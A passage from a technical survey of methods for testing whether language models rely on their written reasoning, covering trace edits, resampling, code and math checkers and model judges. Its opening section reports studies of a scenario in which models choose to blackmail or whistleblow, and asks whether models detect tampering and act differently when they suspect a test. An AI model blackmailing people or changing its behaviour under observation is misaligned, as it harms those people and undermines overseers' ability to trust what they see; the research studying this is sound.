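An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy if not, for example because the experimenter wrote the text by hand or took it from another context. Critics of off-policy edits argue that a model may ignore text that does not fit, so the edits understate how much the model depends on its own reasoning.

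*Thought Branches* tested this in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. The researchers inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. The off-policy sentences were handwritten or taken from other traces by the same model or a different one. For the on-policy version, they had the model generate candidate next sentences and kept those with the intended meaning.

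Off-policy sentences barely changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing, while on-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behavior. The researchers also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. The table gives the share of insertions that had no effect on this nearby text and the share that substantially changed the model's approach. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its approach.

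| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other trace | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
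| Resampled (on-policy) | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences shifted the plan nearly as often as on-policy ones but hardly affected the final outcome, as one would expect if the model briefly followed the sentence and then returned to its earlier course. In mathematics the pattern partly reverses, and on-policy sentences were the most likely to have no effect while handwritten ones were the least likely. The paper suggests that mathematical corrections depend less on context. The objection to off-policy edits is therefore well supported for these two decisions, but it does not hold for every kind of task.

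Arithmetic errors also support the objection. In Phan and colleagues' study, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a wrong conclusion in 17.5% of its unedited grade-school traces, and it gave the right answer after only about one in nine of those. After inserted errors, the R1 models silently recovered on more than half of all problems. Part of this gap must come from difficulty, because a model's own errors tend to occur on problems that are hard for it.

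Off-policy edits can also make a model seem more dependent on its written reasoning than it is. When von Recum and colleagues had another model reword a partial trace without changing its content, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other edit. The rewording had removed many expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. Lanham and colleagues had found almost no effect from paraphrasing much shorter traces. Paraphrasing is therefore not always a neutral control for reasoning models.

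A model might also recognise the edit as tampering and behave differently because it suspects a test. *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* (Napa, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that models recognise such edits. The researchers warned four open models that their traces might have been altered, then altered half of the traces. The models were generally only modestly better than chance at judging whether a trace had been altered, even when the researchers had deleted its second half. Without a warning, the models did no better than chance.

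When Napa and colleagues told the models that a change had occurred and asked where, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of questions. They almost never located a deleted or paraphrased step. These models probably repair edits because the content does not fit rather than because they suspect interference. More capable models may be better at detecting interference.

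### Weaknesses of resampling

Resampling needs a rule for when two sentences count as equivalent, as well as one for outcomes. Bogdan and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and counted two sentences as different if the cosine similarity of their lists was below 0.8. They chose 0.8 because it was the median similarity between the original sentences and their replacements. About half of all replacements therefore count as different, regardless of how much their meaning changed.

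Such a rule could favor some types of sentence. An embedding model may rate "The total is 187" and "The total is 178" as nearly identical, though the number is all that matters in a calculation. The experimenter would then discard the rollouts in which the calculation changed, and underestimate its importance. Calculations also produced fewer replacements that counted as different, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten such replacements. The finding that plans matter more than calculations would be stronger if it also held with other thresholds and with a judge that compared the numbers.

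The strict measure in *Thought Branches* has another problem, because it selects rollouts by what the model writes later. Suppose 80% of rollouts end in blackmail whether or not the model states its plan at a certain point, but every rollout that ends in blackmail states the plan somewhere. Rollouts that never state the plan then never end in blackmail. The strict measure would be 1.61, which is very high, even though removing the sentence had no effect on the blackmail rate. This selection may explain some of the measured importance of planning sentences, since a model is unlikely to write a blackmail email without planning it first.

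The simpler measure avoids this problem, because both sets of rollouts share the same text up to the sentence and the researchers do not select them by what follows. But it can miss dependence that is spread over many sentences. *Thought Branches* shows this with 40 multiple-choice questions for which a hint, such as a professor's opinion, had made a wrong answer more likely. The researchers took traces that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, along with the first sentence of a trace, then the first two, and so on. The rate of the hinted answer usually rose gradually as the model received more of the trace. Removing any one sentence might therefore have changed that rate very little, even though the sentences together raised it.

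On-policy resampling also cannot test text that the model would almost never write, such as a particular false fact, so some questions still require off-policy edits. It takes a lot of compute, since 100 rollouts for each sentence of a 144-sentence trace means 14,400 continuations.

A design that needs less compute generates many traces and resamples each sentence only once. *Thought Branches* used it to study how an 8-billion-parameter model decides whether to interview a job applicant. The researchers grouped similar sentences and averaged how much each group changed the probability of a "yes". The model answered "no" 99% of the time after writing "Therefore, the answer is no", but that sentence had almost no effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the applicant raised the rate of "yes" by as much as 7.5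 percentage points.

### Access to the raw trace

These tests require the raw reasoning trace and the ability to make the model continue from an edited version. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, allow both, but many proprietary models do not, so Napa and colleagues had to leave out the ones they expected to be best at detecting edits.

Anthropic's documentation states that the reasoning text shown to users is a summary and never the raw chain of thought. Users receive the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy, which their program must send back unchanged in later turns. Anthropic's *Extended thinking tips* also rules out prefilling, which means supplying the start of the reasoning for the model to continue. For Claude Mythos Preview, users must request even the summary, according to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes summaries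 as a way to prevent misuse.

An outside researcher who sees only a summary of the reasoning cannot cut the trace at a chosen sentence, replace a step, or resample from the middle. Editing the summary would not change the reasoning that produced the answer. The summary may also omit the brief hesitation or correction that would distinguish repair from bypass. The researcher can still rerun the whole task, change the prompt, or vary how much the model reasons.

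Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, nevertheless report sentence-level results for 16 models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus and o4-mini. They asked each model to explain its reasoning step by step in its visible response. Then they deleted one sentence and put the rest into a new prompt together with the original question. They defined

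score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

where necessity is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency is the share that lead to the original answer when the model receives only that sentence and the question.

For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, necessity was 0.1% for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% for o4-mini. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of the models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks makes the reasoning genuine. But their experiment measured how an answer to a new prompt depends on an explanation supplied in that prompt. For a model with hidden reasoning, such as o4-mini, the edits did not change the hidden reasoning.

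The low scores are weak evidence that the reasoning is decorative, because the new prompt contains the review and a capable model can classify it afresh. Basu and Chakraborty argue that redundancy cannot explain a necessity of 0.1%, since the model would need at least 1,000 independent ways to reach its answer. But one way is enough if it remains available whichever sentence is removed, and classifying the review directly does. Their proof that the score measures causal effects assumes that the model treats the shortened text as genuine reasoning and does not make up for what was removed.

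The high scores are doubtful for a different reason. With the review and one sentence of explanation, o4-mini gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, while guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match it 50% of the time. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in many outputs and counted these as changed. Basu and Chakraborty found a similar fault in their news-classification task, where correcting the program lowered Claude Opus's necessity from 73% to 3.5%. An outcome map for such a test should put unreadable outputs in a separate category.

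## Mathematics and code, where results can be checked

Many tasks in mathematics and programming are not multiple-choice, but a program can still check the result, and that check serves as the outcome map. Applying it is as easy as comparing answer letters, though it can parse an answer incorrectly or fail to detect a change that matters.

### Final values in mathematics

For a calculation, the outcome is usually the final value in a standard form. A program finds the answer in the model's output, strips units and formatting, and converts equivalent expressions to the same form, so 1/2 and 0.50 count as the same result.

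The value can stay the same while the model becomes less sure of it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this on arithmetic and logic problems. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and looked at the scores that the model gave to each possible next token of its answer. The margin is the score of the best correct token minus the score of the best other token, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. They then computed

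confidence loss = 100 × (margin after the original trace − margin after the corrupted trace) / |margin after the original trace|

For answers of several tokens, the comparison used only the first token. If a model writes numbers digit by digit, 18 and 17 begin with the same token, so this measure could miss a change that comparing the final values would catch.

The loss can also be negative. On a set of logic problems, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, was right 99% of the time and had an average loss of −52.5%, so corrupting the trace made it more confident in the correct answer. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model did not depend on its reasoning, but the trace still had a large effect on its confidence, in an unexpected direction.

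### Pass or fail, and the output vector

The simplest outcome for a program is whether it passes a set of tests. A more detailed outcome is the output vector, which lists the program's results on a fixed set of inputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (He, Sharma and David, 2026) uses such vectors to group programs that behave alike.

In a made-up task, a model must round a price to the nearest dollar. In its reasoning, the model plans to add 0.5 and round down. The experimenter changes the plan to use Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds exact halves to the nearest even number. The tests cover only the first three prices in the table.

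| Price | 2.30 | 2.70 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program from the original plan | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Program from the edited plan | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Both programs pass, so a pass-or-fail outcome shows no change, but their output vectors differ on two of the five prices. If 90% of runs with the original reasoning and 20% of runs with the edited reasoning produce the first program, and all other runs produce the second, the total variation distance between the two sets of runs is 0.70 for output vectors and 0 for pass or fail.

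He and colleagues also measure the distance between two programs by scoring each input and averaging the scores. An input scores 0 if the outputs are equal and 1 if they differ, so the distance here is 2/5 = 0.4. The score is 1 if only one program crashes, 0.8 if both crash with different errors, and 0.6 if both crash with the same error. In an edit test, this last score should be 0, since otherwise two identical programs that crash would count as different.

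Matching output vectors do not prove that two programs are equivalent, and *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) points out that no general procedure can decide whether they are. But the risk of missing a difference is easy to calculate. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) shows that if two programs disagree on a share δ of inputs, m random inputs all miss the difference with probability (1 − δ)^m. The two rounding programs disagree on one in 200 whole-cent prices, so a hundred random prices would miss the difference 61% of the time, and a thousand would miss it 0.7% of the time. Including a few exact halves would work better than either random sample.

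Exact matching is too strict when a task allows several valid outputs. BigCodeBench tasks can involve random operations and side effects such as writing files, so He et al. grouped programs for these tasks by which requirements each one satisfied.

Comparing programs as text is a poor substitute for running them. In *Functional Entropy* (2026), a language model trained to judge whether one text implies another put all the sampled programs in one group on more than 80% of Python and SQL tasks. A test that edits the written reasoning would rarely detect an effect on the program if it used this grouping.

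### Edits that imply a particular new result

If an edit implies a specific new answer, a checker can also show whether the result changed correctly. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) gave models a short Python function and an input, and had them write out the value of each variable before stating the output. They then changed one value in this record and asked for the output again. For example, if the function doubles its input and adds 1, a model given 3 writes 6 and then 7. Changing the 6 to 8 makes the record imply an output of 9.

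Somov and colleagues counted a model as consistent if its output matched its own record, and as strongly consistent if its output also matched the edited record. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was consistent in 66% of cases and strongly consistent in 24%, while the largest Qwen3 model was consistent in 74% and strongly consistent in 16%. The gap was smaller in a chemistry grading task, where the model had to add up marks from a checklist. There, the 32-billion-parameter model was consistent in 85% of cases and strongly consistent in 75%. Somov and colleagues suggest that the stronger models calculated the function's output directly, since the prompt still contained the function and its input.

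The score does not distinguish a model that ignores the edit from one that tries to follow it and miscalculates. In the doubling example, an output of 7 would mean that the edit had no lasting effect, 9 would mean that the model followed it, and 11 would mean that something else went wrong. Recording these three outcomes separately would preserve the distinction. Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning, so their results apply to a written record that the prompt asks for.

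### What follows a corrupted step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, used forced continuation to study how dependence varies with task difficulty. Their main model was Gemma-2-9B, and their questions came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems with numeric answers), MMLU, and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They used only questions the model had answered correctly with at least three steps of reasoning. They inserted an error about a quarter, half, or three quarters of the way through the reasoning and let the model continue to a new answer.

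If the new answer was wrong, they classified the continuation as propagation. If it was right, they used a language model to classify the continuation as bypass or repair. They obtained 21,238 continuations from 7,691 correctly answered questions.

| Questions | Accuracy before editing | Bypass | Repair | Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
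| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Propagation rises as accuracy falls, but the edits also differed between datasets. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On the other two sets, they inserted false statements that, for example, asserted a wrong answer, ruled out the correct one or contradicted a premise. The difference in propagation could therefore come from the edits rather than the difficulty.

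### Separating difficulty from the type of edit

To separate the two explanations, Jia and Mu added the missing combinations. They inserted false statements into GSM8K reasoning, and changed numbers in the reasoning for multistep arithmetic, a harder task from BIG-Bench Hard. This gives a two-by-two comparison of propagation rates:

| Type of edit | GSM8K | Multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Changed number or operation | 3.9% | 64.5% |
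| False statement | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Each row covers one type of edit. Propagation is higher on the harder task by 60.6 percentage points in the first row and 12.1 in the second, so dependence is greater there with either type of edit. The type of edit makes little difference on GSM8K, but on multistep arithmetic, changing a number causes 45.9 points more propagation than a false statement does.

Jia and Mu also fitted a statistical model to 28,584 continuations. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the variation that the model explained, the type of edit for 0.8% and their interaction for 0.4%. These shares understate how much the type of edit can matter. The hardest of the model's four difficulty levels included only edits that changed numbers, so the large effect of those edits on multistep arithmetic could be counted as an effect of difficulty. In the two-by-two table, the rate is high (64.5%)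 only when the calculation is hard and the edit corrupts the calculation itself.

Comparing subjects within MMLU gives better evidence for the role of difficulty, because all its questions have four options and received the same kinds of edit. Propagation was 7.5% in high-school psychology, where the model was right 93% of the time, and 52.2% in college mathematics, where it was right 36% of the time. Each of the five kinds of false statement also caused more propagation on BIG-Bench Hard than on MMLU, by 12 to 24 points. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, since adding 1 to a number had nearly the same effect as doubling it.

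Some of the rise may be unrelated to the content of the edits. On a hard question, a model sometimes only barely reaches the correct answer, and any disturbance could change it. Jia and Mu kept only questions that the model had answered correctly, and all their edits introduced errors, so they had no placebo edit to show how often a harmless change would lead to a wrong answer. That rate is probably higher on hard questions. This objection applies less to the multistep arithmetic result, because false statements disturbed the same kind of problem and caused far less propagation than changed numbers did.

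The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a less accurate model, where propagation was 12.4% on GSM8K, 62.8% on MMLU and 65.5% on BIG-Bench Hard. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, it was 5.1%, 2.7% and 16.8%. But for this model, the researchers edited the numbered steps it writes after its reasoning trace, when it may already have worked out the answer. The low rates are therefore weak evidence about how much the model depends on the trace itself.

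Difficulty here is relative to the model, so these results agree with the earlier finding by Lanham and colleagues that smaller models tended to depend more on their reasoning. The results also depend on letting the model continue reasoning after the corrupted step. When Ye and colleagues forced Llama 3.1 8B to answer GSM8K problems immediately after that step, its confidence loss was above 96%. The model had not yet finished the calculation, so it had little basis for the right answer, even if it would have ignored the error had it continued.

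### What the checker decides and what a judge decides

Jia and Mu used four differently worded prompts to have the judge reclassify the 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error. The share classified as bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across the prompts. One source of disagreement was continuations that use the correct number without mentioning the wrong one, which count as repair under some wordings and as bypass under others.

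The split between propagation and everything else necessarily stayed the same, because the judge saw only continuations already outside the propagation group. The result shows that the judge's wording affects the reason given for an unchanged answer, but not whether the answer is counted as changed.

As a separate check, two human annotators each classified 500 continuations without seeing the existing labels. They agreed with each other in every case about whether the error had propagated. Their combined judgment matched Jia and Mu's labels for 96.2% of continuations on that question, but for only 76.0% when bypass and repair were separate categories. Most of the mismatches were continuations that the judge had labeled repair and the annotators labeled bypass, so the repair rates in the first table are probably too high.

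Checkable answers give a stable measure of how often an edit to the reasoning changes the result, but an experimenter who wants to report bypass and repair separately has to validate that distinction another way.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the traces of twelve open reasoning models. They counted a model as faithful only if the flawed reasoning had some effect and the model's reasoning and answer remained consistent, with any change of position explained. For code, they counted an answer as correct if it passed all public tests. The average score was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, compared with 70% for legal questions. But most failures came from inconsistency, for instance when a model corrected the flaw without saying so, so the low scores do not mean that reasoning has less effect on code and mathematics than on legal questions.

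The checker can also fail. When the annotators reread 35 BIG-Bench Hard continuations that Jia and Mu had counted as propagation, they found that 14 had the right answer. In most of these, the program had picked up a stray "A" from the text. In a small random sample, the annotators found propagation in 6 of 25 BIG-Bench Hard continuations, compared with 11 under the original labels, and in 4 of 27 MMLU continuations. The gap between the two benchmarks is therefore less certain than it appears in the main table. The errors occurred on tasks whose answers are words or letters, and none appeared in the sampled GSM8K and MMLU continuations.

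### Code with and without reasoning

Another way to test dependence is to switch the reasoning off. Huang, Pang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* with Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without a reasoning trace. The model attempted each of 866 Python tasks five times in each mode. The tasks came from HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro, which ask for a function that solves a problem and a second function that uses it, and from BugsInPy, which contains real bugs from open-source projects.

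| Benchmark | Tasks | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning | Runs with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Pro | 164 | 71.1% | 76.5% | 2 of 5 |
| MBPP Pro | 374 | 68.1% | 69.5% | 0 of 5 |
| BugsInPy | 328 | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4 of 5 |

Reasoning helped on average, but the model solved most of the function-writing tasks without it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility*, also found that the benefit of reasoning for code varied across six models. Comparing results with and without reasoning shows whether having a trace helps, but not which part of the trace helped or whether its content mattered more than the extra computation.

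### Writing a program from half a trace

To see how much of the trace was necessary, Huang and colleagues stored one trace per task from each of four reasoning models. They added the first quarter, half or three quarters of each trace to the original task and had Qwen3-32B write a program. They switched off Qwen3-32B's own reasoning because it might otherwise have filled in the missing part.

They compared these programs with programs that Qwen3-32B wrote from the complete traces. This rerun baseline is needed because writing a new program can change the result even when nothing is missing from the trace. For one model's traces on BugsInPy, the original patches fixed 5.8% of the bugs, new patches from the complete traces fixed 6.8%, and new patches from half traces fixed 5.7%. Removing half the trace therefore lowered the fix rate by 1.1 percentage points, but a comparison with the original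 patches would have shown a drop of only 0.1 points.

Keeping only the first half of the trace caused no statistically significant drop in any comparison, but the second half may still have had an effect. On the two function-writing benchmarks, the pass rate with half traces was lower in seven of eight comparisons, and it was 1.4 points lower on average across all eight. This pattern is consistent with the later reasoning helping a little, although the comparisons share the same tasks and so are not independent evidence.

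The statistical tests could not have detected drops of this size. The largest was on HumanEval Pro, from 79.3% to 76.2%, or about five of the 164 tasks. Huang and colleagues used McNemar's test, which considers only the tasks whose result changed. If five tasks went from pass to fail and none went the other way, the p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They also corrected for running 180 tests, which lowers the threshold for the smallest p-value to about 0.0003. To reach that threshold, at least 13 tasks, or 8%, would have to change in the same direction.

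The test also had little room to find an effect, because Qwen3-32B can solve most of these tasks with no trace at all. For its own stored traces, the pass rates were:

| Part of the trace supplied | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| First quarter | 72.0% | 67.9% |
| First half | 74.2% | 69.5% |
| First three quarters | 76.2% | 69.3% |
| All | 76.8% | 70.1% |

The top row comes from the separate comparison with reasoning switched off. On HumanEval Pro, the complete trace adds 5.7 points, and the first half alone adds only 3.1. These differences are too small to be sure of, but they fit a gradual contribution from the whole trace at least as well as they fit a useless second half. To support a claim of independence, the experimenter would have to decide beforehand how large a drop would matter and collect enough data to rule out a drop of that size.

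Two programs that both pass can still differ, as in the rounding example, and Huang and colleagues did not compare output vectors. For traces from the other three models, the experiment measures how useful the text is to Qwen3-32B, not how much the model that wrote the text depended on it.

### Proofs and large patches

A proof usually has no final value to compare, because the question already states the conclusion. The closest equivalent to a test suite is a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language and passes or fails it. If an experimenter edits the model's written reasoning to replace a plan to use induction with a plan to argue by contradiction, the model may write a valid proof either way, and the verdict will then be the same. The experimenter could instead record the proof's method or intermediate results.

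Proofs in ordinary language must be translated into a formal language before they can be checked, and the translator may correct an error along the way. The checker would then approve reasoning that the model did not write. *FaithformBench* (2026) tests translation with 12,784 pairs of reasoning steps, each an original step and a deliberately corrupted version. A language model judged that 97.8% of the corruptions made the step invalid. Such pairs could test whether a translator preserves the errors that an edit test introduces.

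Checking only the final value of a calculation leaves a similar gap, because faulty steps can still lead to a correct value. Ye and colleagues cite benchmark results in which more than half of the correct answers on complex tasks followed reasoning with significant errors. An edit that added or removed such an error would not change the final value.

Tests for large software patches cover only part of what a patch does. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined patches that AI systems had written for real issues in open-source projects and that had passed the benchmark's tests. In newly generated tests, 29.6% of them behaved differently from the developers' own patches. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that this was 260 of 877 patches, and that running all the developers' existing tests exposed only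 68 as incorrect. People inspected 77 of the patches that behaved differently and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51.

This uncertainty is a serious problem for measuring correctness but a smaller one for measuring dependence, because a consistent difference in behavior counts as an effect even if nobody can say which behavior is right.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from a project's history may check for one specific change instead of any valid solution. If editing the reasoning leads the model to an equally good fix that fails such a test, the lower pass rate is evidence that the model depends on its reasoning, but not that its work got worse.

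A patch can also have effects that the tests don't measure. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would not accept about half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. An edit to the reasoning could change whether a maintainer would accept the patch while every test still passes. For large patches, an experimenter can record each test's result, the patch's behavior on additional inputs and the files it changes, and measure how much each varies between unedited runs.

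## Free prose, and how to decide that two answers mean the same

A test suite can't check free prose, such as a letter of advice, so when an experimenter edits the reasoning behind it, the outcome map has to capture what the prose means. There are five common ways to build such a map.

A good method for comparing answers should detect changes in meaning and ignore changes that affect only the wording. For example, a model might write "the dose is 5 mg" after its original reasoning and "the dose is 50 mg" after its reasoning has been edited. The sentences differ by one character, but the second dose is ten times the first.

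### Embedding similarity

The experimenter can compare the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for the two texts:

cosine similarity(a, b) = (E(a) · E(b)) / (|E(a)| × |E(b)|)

Here E(a) is the list for text a, the dot means multiplying entries in the same position and adding the results, and |E(a)| is the length of the list as a vector. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction.

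Embedding models handle numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two candidate answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. The models placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 embedding models on physical measurements. They ranked the measurements by embedding similarity and by true distance, and measured the agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. The models averaged 0.36, and the best reached 0.50. Two popular models rated 2.5 liters as more similar to 7.5 liters than to 3 liters, probably because "2.5" and "7.5" look more alike as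 text. Reweighting the entries of the embeddings to fit the true distances helped only slightly, so the cosine formula is not the main problem.

An embedding model would therefore probably rate the two doses as nearly identical. It might also rate "5 mg" and "0.005 g" as different, because the models often failed to place equal quantities in different units close together.

### Grouping by mutual entailment

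One text entails another if the second follows from the first. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, counted two answers as equivalent if each entails the other in the context of the question. They used this rule to measure how uncertain a model is about its answer:

1. Sample several answers to one question.
2. Compare each answer with one member of every existing group, using a smaller model trained to recognize entailment.
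3. Add the answer to a group if entailment holds in both directions. Otherwise, start a new group.
4. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and compute the entropy of the groups.

semantic entropy = − the sum, over all groups c, of p(c) × log p(c)

If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy of the exact texts is 0.94. Grouping the first two, which mean the same, lowers it to 0.33. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) uses each group's share of the sampled answers as its probability when the model's own probabilities are not available.

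Comparing semantic entropies would be a mistake in an edit test, because semantic entropy measures the spread within one set of answers. If every run recommends 5 mg before the edit and 50 mg after it, the entropy is 0 both times. The experimenter should instead pool the answers from both conditions, group them by meaning once, and compute the total variation distance between the two conditions' distributions over those groups. Here the distance is 1, because the two doses contradict each other and fall into separate groups.

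Kuhn and colleagues checked their entailment model against 300 hand-labeled answers and found it 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. But the rule can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about the launch of a television service, where the rule put "in 1998" and "on 1 October 1998" in separate groups because the full date entails the year but not the reverse.

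For short factual claims, they used a looser rule that treats two answers as the same if one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under that rule, "5 mg" matches both "5 mg once a day" and "5 mg twice a day", which contradict each other, so how the answers are grouped can depend on the order in which they arrive.

Long texts are harder to group because they contain many claims, and two texts may agree on only some of them. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model list the factual claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then compared short answers to those questions. An edit test on essays could work similarly, with one fixed list of questions for both conditions.

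Some newer methods, such as *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), group answers by embedding distance instead of entailment. This may make little difference on ordinary questions. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), embedding clusters matched human groupings about as well as entailment did. But it would bring back the problem with numbers for the two doses.

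### A model as the judge

A general-purpose language model can also decide whether two texts are equivalent, or score how similar they are. The experimenter can then measure dependence as the share of pairs that the judge calls different, or as

1 − average similarity score

A capable judge asked whether the two sentences recommend the same dose will normally answer no. A score for overall similarity is less predictable. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) had seven models rate, from 0 to 100, the similarity of pairs of Wikipedia passages that differed in only one sentence. When each passage was a single sentence and the change was an added "not", the average score ranged from 18 to 52, depending on the judge.

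The judges differed even more on longer passages. When one sentence out of 15 to 19 was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or above, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. An experimenter who counted scores of 90 or more as "the same" would find almost no changes with GPT-5.6 Sol and many with GPT-4o. Neither judge is clearly wrong, because most of the passage is the same.

The wording of the prompt also affects the scores. With the open model Gemma 4 as judge, passages with a negated sentence averaged 81 when the prompt described bands of scores and 91 when it did not. A rubric adapted from a standard test of sentence similarity lowered the average to 64. Aksoy and colleagues did not test passages with altered numbers, but a two-page letter with a wrong dose would probably score high too. An equivalence judge should therefore compare the doses directly.

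### Extracting a stance or property

An extractor f reduces each text to one property, such as a dose, a recommendation, or a position for or against a claim. Two texts a and b count as the same if f(a) = f(b), and dependence is the total variation distance between the distributions of that property. The extractor can be a simple program or another language model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), for instance, a language model labels whether a forecaster's reasoning accepts, weighs, rejects or does not mention a piece of evidence.

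If f extracts the dose in milligrams, the pair becomes 5 and 50, and the experimenter can also see how far apart they are. If f extracts only whether the text recommends the drug, both sentences give "yes" and the change goes undetected. The experimenter must therefore know beforehand which property the edit should affect.

Extraction can fail even when the property is simple. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to the outputs of five reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. The choice of rule changed the models' scores and their ranking. Having each model restate its answer after the word "Answer:" gave scores 1.2 to 5 points higher than the best rule for that model.

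In an edit test, restating the answer gives the model another chance to work it out, so the model could undo the effect of the edit. Jo and colleagues note that the restated answer sometimes differs from the one in the text.

### The probability of the original text

The fifth method needs only one output. It measures how much the log-probability of the original output drops after the reasoning is edited, as *LIFT* did for single reasoning steps. Suppose the original output is "the dose is 5 mg", and the edit lowers the probability of the token "5" from 0.90 to 0.05 without changing the probabilities of the other tokens. The effect is ln(0.90 / 0.05) ≈ 2.89.

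Researchers often divide the effect by the number of tokens, because longer texts otherwise tend to show larger effects. If the sentence has six tokens, the effect is 0.48 per token, but it falls below 0.01 per token if the same dose appears once in a 300-token letter, even though the advice has changed just as much.

The table summarizes how the five methods treat the two doses.

| Method | Likely result for 5 mg and 50 mg | Main weakness |
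|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | Nearly the same | Similar wording can outweigh a changed number |
| Mutual entailment | Different, because the doses contradict each other | Extra detail can count as a difference |
| Model judge | Different if the prompt is about the dose, uncertain if it is about overall similarity | Scores depend on the judge, the prompt and the length of the text |
| Extraction | Different if the extractor records the dose | Misses any change in other properties |
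| Probability of the original text | A large drop for the short sentence | A small drop per token in a long text |

### How reliable model judges are

Judges do well at comparing a short answer with a reference answer. In *SciEGQA* (2025), a majority vote of several judges matched human judgments on 184 of 200 answers (92%, kappa 0.80). In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with human annotators on 90% to 93% of answers (kappa 0.82 to 0.88).

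Edit tests on free prose have no reference answer, so a judge has to compare the answers with each other, which seems harder than comparing each one with a reference. In *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026), judges scored how closely the five responses in a list agreed in meaning. Their score matched the experts' score exactly for 66% of 100 lists and was within one point for 91%.

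A high overall correlation can also hide poor performance on some pairs. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) covers three judges that scored whether two database entries describe the same thing. Their scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 to 0.92 overall, but only at 0.23 to 0.41 among truly matching pairs when the prompts exposed labels. Part of that drop is probably statistical, because the annotators gave nearly all matching pairs a very high score, leaving little variation to predict. The overall correlation therefore mostly reflects how well the judges separate obvious matches from obvious mismatches, but an edit test often depends on finer distinctions.

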